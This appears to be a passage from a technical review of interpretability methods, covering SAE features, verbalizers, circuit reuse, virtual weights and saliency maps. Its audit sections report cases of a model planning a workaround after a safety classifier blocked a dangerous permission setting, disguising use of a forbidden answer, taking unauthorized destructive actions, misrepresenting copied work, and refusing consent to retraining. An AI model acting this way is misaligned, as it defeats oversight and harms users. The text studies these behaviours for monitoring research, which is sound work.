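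The researchers looked for evidence of the negative judgment by comparing the feature with emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors all represented negative, agitated emotions. "Hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" ranked highest, but their cosine similarity to the feature was only 0.13. This is well above chance, since two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01. Still, very little of the feature's direction lies along any one of these emotions. A small component can matter when the activation is strong, as Chanin and colleagues found for "short". Their test would also work here. A researcher could remove the emotional component from the feature's direction and steer with the rest. If the refusals disappeared, Anthropic's explanation would be much stronger.

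The result also shows that a single steering strength isn't enough to describe a feature's effect. Someone who compared only the table's figures for strong amplification and suppression would get 10% − 10% = 0 and might conclude that the feature does nothing. Unlike the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues studied, this feature can have opposite effects depending on how much of it the researchers add.

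### Two readings of a blocked permission

In another episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate but immediately planned a way around it. The classifier caught this attempt too, and the model then wrote a script without the setting.

A "policy violation" feature fired when the model first tried to use the setting and again when it acknowledged the block. As it wrote out its plan, another policy-violation feature fired, along with features for evasion and secrecy, although the text mentioned none of these. One might conclude from the features alone that the model knew it was doing something wrong and was hiding it.

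The verbalizer's descriptions from the time of the first block instead present the workaround as legitimate, with phrases such as "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern". Anthropic reconciles the two readings by proposing that the features track whether the model is circumventing a check, but not whether it regards this as wrong.

This is plausible, because a locksmith opening a client's door is also getting past a lock. But it depends on the policy-violation and secrecy features carrying no disapproval, while Anthropic's explanation of the "unsafe and risky code" feature depends on that feature carrying some. Both explanations can be true, since they concern different features. The researchers could test whether the policy-violation and secrecy features are neutral by comparing them with the emotion vectors.

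The readings may also conflict because they come from different times. The descriptions come from the moment of the first block, while the secrecy features fired later, as the model wrote out its plan. Both readings could be accurate if the model's internal state changed in between. The researchers could check this by comparing the two tools' outputs on the same tokens throughout the episode.

The verbalizer's output may also reflect a justification that the model was constructing, not necessarily a settled view. In another episode, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, used it, and disguised having done so. As the model explained that this was unintentional, features for rationalizing theft fired and the verbalizer's output mentioned "argumentative momentum toward self-justification", so both tools indicated that the explanation was an excuse. Anthropic reports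 no such features for the blocked permission, which is weak evidence that the model wasn't making excuses in that case.

A better test of Anthropic's reconciliation would be to repeat the task with the model given explicit permission to bypass the check. If the features track only circumvention, they should fire about as strongly as before. If they fire much less, they track something closer to wrongdoing. Researchers would still have to steer with the features to find out whether the features contributed to the workaround.

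### Calm vectors and destructive actions

The names of some vectors were poor guides to their effects. Anthropic's researchers make emotion vectors by contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. They make persona vectors in a similar way, by prompting models to act with different personalities. They tested how both kinds affected destructive actions, meaning operations that are hard to reverse and that the user hadn't authorized, such as deleting files.

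The researchers cut off real coding transcripts just before a destructive action and sampled new continuations while steering the model. They used an earlier version in which the problem was more pronounced.

| Vectors | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
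| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The persona vectors had the effects their names suggest, but the emotion vectors didn't. Going by the names, a peaceful assistant should be safer than a paranoid one. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and think, as rumination does in people. The names may still describe the stories accurately, but the researchers couldn't learn from the stories how each emotion affects deliberation.

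Of the three conflicts, this one has the best evidence, because observations of the unsteered model agree with the steering results. In similar transcripts, positive-emotion vectors were more active on average before a destructive action than before a harmless decision to stop and think, while negative-emotion and careful-persona vectors were less active. An alarm that goes off when the model seems frustrated would therefore tend to go off less often before a destructive action than before a harmless pause.

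Both sets of results are averages over scenarios, so some scenarios may show the opposite effect. The researchers also measured each steering effect as the difference between adding a vector and subtracting it. This difference could be close to zero for a vector that reduces the behavior whether it is added or subtracted, as with the "unsafe and risky code" feature. The reported effects aren't zero, but the measure could have hidden others.

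### Effects that changed during training

The researchers also tested whether post-training had caused the misbehavior. They collected transcripts containing various kinds of misbehavior, cut each one off just before the misbehavior occurred, and sampled continuations from the final model and from the model before post-training. Cheating on tasks and exceeding instructions increased the most after post-training, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly.

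They then looked for the features responsible, but found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. If a feature's activation doubles from 1 to 2 while its effect per unit of activation falls from 1 to 0.3, its contribution to the behavior falls from 1 to 0.6. A researcher who looked only at activations would wrongly conclude that training had increased the feature's influence.

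The researchers found no clear correlation between features' causal effects and the changes in their activation. In some cases, they learned more by searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of the behavior. The results suggested that post-training had directly rewarded very similar actions.

Anthropic trained its SAE on a single snapshot from post-training, made the verbalizer from an earlier version, and analyzed episodes from several versions. A label or steering result from one version of the model may therefore not hold for the next. The feature directions may still be useful in the final model, but their effects would have to be retested there.

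### Summarizing a whole turn

Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or wording. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson propose the turn-averaged SAE, which produces a shorter summary, in the same June 2026 collection of notes as Goel and colleagues. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, then train an SAE to reconstruct this average. For a turn of 1,000 tokens, an ordinary SAE with 50 active features per token gives a reader 50,000 activations to interpret, while a turn-averaged SAE with 50 active features gives 50 for the whole turn.

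Both kinds of SAE were trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, using a large collection of chats. In one chat, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged the two sets of features. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using turn-averaged features and 95% of the time using ordinary ones. Ordinary features have an advantage in this test because they often represent specific words in the turn. When asked which set described a turn more completely, the judge chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. That preference doesn't show that these features explain what the model did.

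Averaging can also hide brief events. If a feature has a strength of 10 on five tokens out of 1,000 and zero on the rest, its average strength is only 0.05. The average could therefore miss a burst of secrecy features during one line of a long reply, although monitoring the maximum would catch it. Researchers could use the maximum to find suspicious transcripts and turn-averaged features to learn what each transcript is about.

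### Later system cards

By June, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to every transcript for most of post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports more cases in which a label poorly described what happened in an episode. For example, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model copied from a reference solution and presented the result as ordinary engineering.

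The researchers also had a Claude-based investigator use a verbalizer to find places where the model's internal state didn't match its stated reasoning. In one simulated conversation, the model refused to consent to retraining but wrote that it wouldn't sabotage anything. On the same tokens, the verbalizer's output included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns against reading this as the model's real attitude. The reply mentions sabotage to rule it out, so the verbalizer may have identified the topic correctly but got the model's position wrong.

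The transcript can sometimes show whether a verbalizer's description is correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an early version that reported results from test games between two computer opponents. According to the verbalizer, the model "never actually ran it in the session", which was true because the model had no way to run code. By contrast, when Mythos 5 ended a search early, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned an exhausted token budget, although a counter in the transcript showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. Either the model had misjudged its budget or the verbalizer had confabulated, and the descriptions alone can't show which.

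The SAE and the verbalizer also gave conflicting evidence about whether models represent the grader that will score their work. In one episode, about 10% of the verbalizer's descriptions concerned a grader, but the researchers found no SAE feature for one. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. But the task's instructions mentioned a reward, so the descriptions might have reflected the instructions rather than reasoning about a grader.

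In June, Anthropic tested this more thoroughly on a different version of Mythos 5. The researchers made vectors by contrasting descriptions of an assistant writing code with similar descriptions that mentioned grading. In the coding tasks most vulnerable to exploitation, activations matched these vectors more closely on transcripts that the verbalizer had linked to graders. The researchers again did not find the concept with the SAE, either because it had no suitable feature or because they couldn't recognize one.

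Suppressing the representation of grading made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. It also reduced the reward the model earned for its behavior. The representation therefore affects how the model presents its work. However, rewriting the prompts to resemble ordinary use also reduced these habits, even though the verbalizer's measure of grader awareness fell only modestly, so other aspects of the training prompts must contribute too.

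Anthropic scored each audit transcript for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents the situation as a test. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a score of at least 6 means that the internal readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Some of the other 57% may also show awareness, because scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence and awareness with no connection to a choice.

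A judge model assigns these scores by reading descriptions, so a high score is an interpretation of one transcript, not a measured effect. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Anthropic had measured this for an early version of Mythos Preview by suppressing three vectors related to evaluation awareness. Misaligned behavior increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated with misuse more often. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

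## Mechanisms found on one input and mechanisms shared by many

Anthropic's auditors explained single episodes. An explanation of one episode helps predict others only if the same mechanism produces them. Researchers can check this by tracing a circuit for each of many inputs and comparing the circuits. The answer depends on how large the circuits' parts are and on whether circuits with different parts can do the same job.

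### Counting the parts that recur

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits in five language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, easy science exam questions, and hard science exam questions.

They took 1,000 examples of each task and paired each with an altered version that has a different answer. They then used a form of integrated gradients to estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the correct answer. The 10% of parts with the highest scores form the circuit $C_i$ for input $i$.

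The consensus circuit $S_P$ contains every part $c$ that appears in at least a fraction $P$ of the $n$ single-input circuits:

$$S_P = \left\{c : \frac{|\{i : c \in C_i\}|}{n} \ge P\right\}$$

Reuse is the average share of a single-input circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit:

$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose a model has five components, A to E, and a researcher traces circuits for four inputs. A appears in all four circuits, B in two, C and D in one each, and E in none. With $P$ = 50%, the consensus circuit is A and B.

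| Input | Circuit | Share in the consensus circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 1 |
| 3 | A, C | ½ |
| 4 | A, D | ½ |

Reuse is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.75. The consensus circuit fully describes the first two inputs but leaves out C and D, which may distinguish the other two. Raising $P$ to 100% leaves only A in the consensus circuit and lowers Reuse to 0.5.

Li and Subramani measured Reuse for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons. The models have between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. At $P$ = 50%, the median Reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons.

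Even a Reuse of 3.9% is more than chance would produce. If each circuit were a random tenth of the model's neurons, each neuron would appear in about 10% of the circuits, so none would reach the 50% threshold and Reuse would be zero. Still, about 96% of a typical neuron circuit lies outside the consensus. At a threshold of 85%, Reuse is effectively zero for neurons but averages 60.8% for components.

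### Circuits that recur in every task

A component that recurs across addition problems may simply be one that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani tested this by ablating each task's consensus circuit and measuring accuracy on all six tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit of task $B$. The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from the other five:

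$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 70 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 69 points on average, then the addition circuit is important for addition, but the 1-point gap means it is hardly specific to it.

The researchers repeated everything with a second attribution method, relevance patching, which often selects different parts.

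| Parts | Attribution method | Median Reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

It is hard to summarize how a model does a task because circuits made of whole components recur from input to input but are nearly the same for every task, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but few of their neurons recur. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced activations with an average value instead of zero.

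Circuit size helps explain the results for components. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so a circuit with 10% of its components has 24. On addition problems, an average of 23.7 of these 24 were MLP blocks. If the circuit for each input instead consisted of 24 MLP blocks chosen at random from the 26, each block would appear in 92% of the circuits, all 26 would be in the consensus circuit, and Reuse would be 100%. High Reuse in this model is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Removing nearly all of the MLP blocks also, unsurprisingly, damages every task.

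Relevance patching selects fewer MLP blocks. The average gap is 5.4 points, but it is about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani compared the consensus circuits and ablated only the components that belonged to one of them. For most tasks, this reduced accuracy on the other tasks at least as much as on the task whose components were ablated. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

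Components that serve every task may still be worth understanding. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in the consensus circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads attends mainly to the start-of-text marker, whatever the prompt. Li and Subramani suggest that such components perform general operations that many behaviors depend on. A consensus circuit made of them would explain little about any one behavior.

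### What a consensus circuit leaves out

SAE features are more interpretable than neurons and smaller than components, but they do not seem to resolve the dilemma. Li and Subramani tested them in Gemma-2-2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer, and found that they behaved much like neurons. Average Reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components, and the specificity gap was almost the same as for neurons. The main advantage of features was that they gave smaller circuits. The average consensus circuit had 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons.

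Much of the difference in Reuse came from addition, where Reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. This is some evidence that features capture regularities that individual neurons don't. Larger SAEs, with about 65,000 features per layer, didn't raise Reuse on any of the three tasks the researchers checked.

In name completion, the consensus circuit consists of 256 features that recur in at least half of the examples, yet ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. When the researchers ablated the top 10% of features for each example separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats (natural-log units). A fall of 12 nats makes the name about 160,000 times less probable. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the wording of the prompt, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

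This comparison is uneven because the top 10% for one example is roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, several times more than the consensus circuit, and ablating that many could do damage for other reasons. A fairer test would ablate 256 of each example's own features. Even so, the features that recur most are clearly not necessary for the answer, so an analyst who studied only the consensus circuit would not learn how the model chooses the name.

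### Different circuits that do the same job

Low Reuse doesn't prove that a model uses a different mechanism for every input. If two connections carry the same information, either would do, so one circuit may include the first and another circuit the second. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this possibility with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

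The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed condition. The task is the same in every condition, and only the frequency of the words changes. They extracted a circuit three times for each condition in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. Each circuit comes from a set of examples rather than a single input.

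In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared an average of 36.6% of their combined connections. But repeated extractions from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the apparent difference between bands came from the extraction procedure.

The connections found in all five conditions recovered 71% of a full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the connections found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest.

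Interchangeable connections can explain why a majority core works so much better than a strict one. Suppose the model has two connections that do the same job, and each of the five extracted circuits keeps one of them at random. The chance that all five keep the same one is 2 × (½)⁵, or 1 in 16, so the strict core will usually contain neither. But one of the two must appear in at least three circuits, so the majority core will always contain a working connection.

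Two further tests support the idea of a shared mechanism:

- The researchers added connections found in only one band to the strict core. This raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on the band they came from.
- They replaced the model's activations at the last position with activations from a prompt in another band. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time.

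One difference between rare and common words was that the models' answers settled later for rare words, 78–90% of the way through the layers compared with 61–72% for common words. The cause is unknown, and a list of shared connections wouldn't show the delay.

Their results also suggest caution about circuits made of whole components. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the extraction didn't select. These extra connections can make an incomplete circuit seem complete. In the largest model, keeping them raised the strict core's apparent accuracy by 85 percentage points.

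### How far a common mechanism extends

The copying experiment holds the task fixed by design, which favors finding a single mechanism. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, but it also varied only the frequency of the words. When researchers change more about the task, circuits transfer less well. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant, while in 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did.

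On a task about objects in boxes, the Qwen2.5-7B circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighboring positions shared 60–76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. Transfer also weakened with distance, so in this case structural differences accompanied functional ones. A researcher who tested only neighboring positions would overestimate how general the mechanism is.

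Shared components don't guarantee a shared mechanism, because the same attention head can respond to different information on different inputs. Franco and colleagues traced name completion in four languages and found that the circuits reuse components across languages, but the signals passed between them are often specific to one language. Circuits for related languages tended to be more alike. A list of components could therefore seem to describe one circuit for all four languages, even though a description of what the heads respond to in English might fail in another language.

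These results leave two possible explanations for the low Reuse of neurons. The model may use different but interchangeable neurons on each input, or it may compute the answer in a different way each time. Swapping circuits between inputs could show which explanation is right.

### A common core for a concept

Some evidence for a common core comes from attribution graphs for single prompts. Researchers usually trace such a graph back from the model's next token, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces it back from a concept, such as toxicity. The paper trains a linear probe to detect the concept. For each prompt, it then explains the score $\theta \cdot x$, which measures how far the activation $x$ points in the probe's direction $\theta$.

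Two graphs for the same prompt can describe different mechanisms if they trace different outputs. On prompts about toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, ablating features found only in the concept graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Ablating features found only in the next-token graph changed the token on every prompt but left the score at 101.8. Researchers should therefore compare graphs across prompts only if the graphs trace the same kind of output.

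Palit and colleagues built concept graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using 100 prompts for each concept. The graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared in them 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The researchers interpret these features as a shared core and the variation as peripheral.

This is weaker evidence than the copying experiment. If a random feature appears in 2% of the graphs, a feature that appears six times as often would be in only 12%, far too few for a consensus circuit with a 50% threshold. Choosing features for their ability to predict the score also favors those that recur, because a feature that appears on one prompt in 100 can't predict much about the other 99. And the comparison counts how often features appear, without ablating the recurring ones to see whether the concept depends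 on them.

Some of the features do recur often, but this doesn't always mean that they represent the concept. As with the name-completion features, they may be responding to a format that the inputs share. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared on 87 of 100 prompts, and it was about equally active on positive and negative ones. Palit and colleagues think that it detects the kind of text, which was mostly film reviews. A feature for reasoning appeared on 71 reasoning prompts and on none of the prompts that required only recall. The examples that activate it most strongly are comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may respond to how the questions are phrased.

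### Reading the weights directly

A researcher could avoid comparing circuits by reading the model's weights, which are the same for every input. The virtual weight between two features, introduced above, is the direct effect of one on the other per unit of activation. If virtual weights were reliable, a list of the largest ones would summarize the model without choosing a corpus.

The difficulty is interference, which arises because so many features share the residual stream. The superposition example used three arrows of length one, set 120 degrees apart. If three source features write along these arrows and three target features read along them, the virtual weight between a source and a target is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, since each arrow has length one. The weight is 1 for each of the three matching pairs and −½ for each of the other six. The model may need only the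 matching connections, but this arrangement also produces the other six.

The unwanted connections are called interference weights, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. They trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The direct path from input tokens to output tokens has about 16.8 million virtual weights (4,096 × 4,096). The two matrices that produce them contain only about 2.1 million numbers (2 × 4,096 × 256), so training can't adjust each virtual weight separately.

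In one example, the text so far is "ACETYLCHOLIN" and the model correctly predicts "E". The last token is "IN", and its largest virtual weight on the direct path promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read only the weights might conclude that the model has learned a connection between "IN" and "utions".

The model still gives the right answer, "E", because it adds up the scores from three paths. The direct path as a whole gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". But all three score "E" fairly high, so it has the highest total.

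### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use two measures to find interference weights. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, averaged over a corpus. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to an output token $j$ with probability $p_j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

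The term $p_j(1 - p_j)$ is close to zero when the model gives $j$ a very low probability. In a made-up example, two weights have sources with an activation of 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of ½ × 9 × 0.000001 = 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of ½ × 1 × 0.16 = 0.08, which is about 18,000 times as high even though the weight is a third of the size.

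Helpfulness is the average rise in the training loss when the researchers remove the weight. A positive value means that the weight improves the model's predictions, and a negative value means that it makes them worse. For the same kind of weight, the change in the loss at one position is

$$\Delta \ell = \log\left(1 - p_j\left(1 - e^{-sw}\right)\right) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

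If $w$ is positive and the source is active, the logarithm is always negative. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is positive, and "utions" is never the correct token after "IN", so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.2. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 when that token is wrong and raises it by 0.865 when the token is right. If these numbers hold at every position, the weight helps overall only if the token is correct more than 13.5% of the time. A weight's overall helpfulness is an average of these opposite effects, and Turner and colleagues needed a great deal of data to determine its sign.

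The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective was the weight to "T", followed by the weight to "E", and both are plausible continuations in capital letters. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights promote pieces of Chinese characters and are very helpful.

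Large weights can also mislead when two paths cancel. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. A second path, through attention, carries almost exactly the opposite signal about position. The two paths add up to roughly a constant, so position hardly affects when the feature fires.

### How much of the model remains after pruning

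Many virtual weights do almost nothing. Turner and colleagues removed them starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, equivalent to lowering the correct token's probability by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights first instead raised the loss much more.

The remaining model is still too large to read. The original transformer has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights, counting connections to and from positions and features. Removing 70% of these weights leaves about 99 million. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require an estimated 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is still more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that researchers need better features, and that a better measure of each weight's importance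 would not help much.

Pruning by effectiveness also depends on the corpus. The virtual weights don't depend on any text, but their effectiveness is averaged over about 537 million tokens. A weight with an effectiveness of 0.01 nats on one token in 100 million, and none elsewhere, would average 0.0000000001 nats. That is just below the cutoff for the least effective 70%, so the pruned model would lose a connection that matters on a rare input.

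### From one layer to large models

The one-layer model is good evidence that interference weights exist in trained transformers. The connection from "IN" to "utions" links two ordinary tokens, so the result doesn't depend on whether a transcoder found the right features. The researchers also measured the harm from interference directly, by its effect on the loss. Large models have the same shortage of dimensions, so there is reason to expect interference in them too.

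The percentages may not carry over to other models. This model was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so a larger or better-trained model could have more or less interference. This model also has no normalization, so each path between its nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices. Most large models rescale their activations by an amount that depends on the input, which makes virtual weights only approximate. They also have many layers, so a connection can affect the output through a long chain of later features, and a weight that looks harmless on its own could matter in combination with others.

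Turner and colleagues found that computing helpfulness takes a lot of compute even for this model, and they note that their measures don't scale well to frontier models. Researchers know that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused, but nobody has measured whether the others help or harm the model's predictions. Researchers studying models of that size still depend on estimates that take less compute, such as TWERA, or on graphs for individual prompts, which leave out connections from features that aren't active.

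## When the single-input explanation is the one at fault

Saliency maps (heat maps over an image's pixels) and attribution graphs can be wrong even about the one input they describe. Kim and colleagues tested whether people could tell from saliency maps what a classifier relied on, and compared the results with TCAV scores.

### Captions of known reliability

The researchers collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class. In the others, they replaced a set fraction of the captions with random words. They trained four networks on different versions, so each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

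Each network was tested on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. If its accuracy stayed high, it was judged to be using the picture. By this measure, all four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers some relied on the picture and others on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched these results.

They then showed saliency maps to 50 crowd workers. Each worker saw maps for one network, trained with either none or all of its captions randomized. The maps came from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of a picture. For each class and each kind of map, the worker studied four pictures and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

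The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two kinds of map never both led them to the right answer.

This is good evidence that people can't reliably use such maps to answer a question about a whole class. It is weaker evidence that the maps were wrong about individual pictures, since the workers may have misread accurate maps. The comparison also gives TCAV an advantage, because the researchers checked its scores directly instead of asking people to interpret them.

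The ground truth is approximate too. Accuracy without captions shows whether a network can manage without them, but not whether it follows the picture or the caption when the two conflict. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) tested such conflicts by training five networks with colored letter tags on between 0% and 100% of the training pictures. Four scored 95–97% on untagged pictures, so they would look alike by the earlier measure. But accuracy on pictures with the wrong tag fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose.

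TCAV missed this difference and gave the four networks very similar scores for the objects. Saliency maps did better in one case. The fifth network classified any image without a taxi or cucumber tag as a zebra, whether or not the zebra tag was there, and the maps correctly didn't single out the zebra tag.

### Maps that survive randomization

A saliency map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. After each step, they compared the new map with the original.

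As researchers destroyed what a network had learned, plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions lost their relation to the original almost immediately. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input.

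| | Gradients | Brightness × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2, −1, 1 | 0, −0.1, 1 |
| Random network | −1, 2, −2 | 0, 0.2, −2 |

In both networks, the brightest pixel gets the value with the largest magnitude and the black pixel gets zero, so a map that shows only magnitudes would look much the same, even though the signs of both nonzero values are flipped between the networks.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how far these results generalize, arguing that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the task and the data. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and gave maps clearly different from those of a random network. The test therefore gave no reason to prefer either method.

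Researchers still use the test on new classifiers, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Failing it is a good reason to distrust a method on that task, but passing is weaker evidence that the method is right, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still misrepresent them.

### Two methods that disagree about one example

Accurate single-input methods should mostly agree with each other. Li and Subramani scored the components of language models with integrated gradients and with relevance patching. Both methods multiply the change in a component's activation between a prompt and its altered version by an estimate of how much the answer depends on that component. Integrated gradients uses averaged gradients for this estimate, while relevance patching uses a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from one layer to the next.

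On the same example, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The overlap between two consensus circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while integrated gradients circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For two circuits of 24 components each, these overlaps correspond to about 9 and 17 shared components.

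The choice of method can therefore affect a circuit more than the choice of task. However, the 0.56 is partly due to integrated gradients, which tends to select mostly MLP blocks in the Gemma models. The 0.23 is also above chance, since two random tenths of a model's components would overlap by about 0.05.

When two methods disagree, a test on the model can show which one is wrong. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares two methods on the name-completion task by building circuits of increasing size and measuring how well each circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. On the same model, one method scored 0.87 overall and the other −0.97. Averaging their attributions would have mixed a useful ranking with a very poor one.

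### What an attribution graph leaves out

Attribution graphs give far more detail than saliency maps, but the simplifications that make them readable can remove the most important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give several examples.

Transcoders don't fully reconstruct the model's activations. The average error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest transcoder and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The graph represents the missing part with error nodes, which have no inputs, so a researcher can't trace them back. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual prompts like this one, for which a corpus-wide summary is also least reliable.

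Pruning the graph removes more of the explanation. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the graph explains with features. For one acronym prompt, the default pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Frozen attention patterns cause a different problem, because the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph for the next word traces "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention went there because that word had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, for the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model had recognized 1945 as correct. Looking further, the researchers found three "correct answer"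 features, and interventions showed that these played a crucial role.

The graph also omits inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. In Haiku, features for well-known names suppress "can't answer" features. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, for which these features were active.

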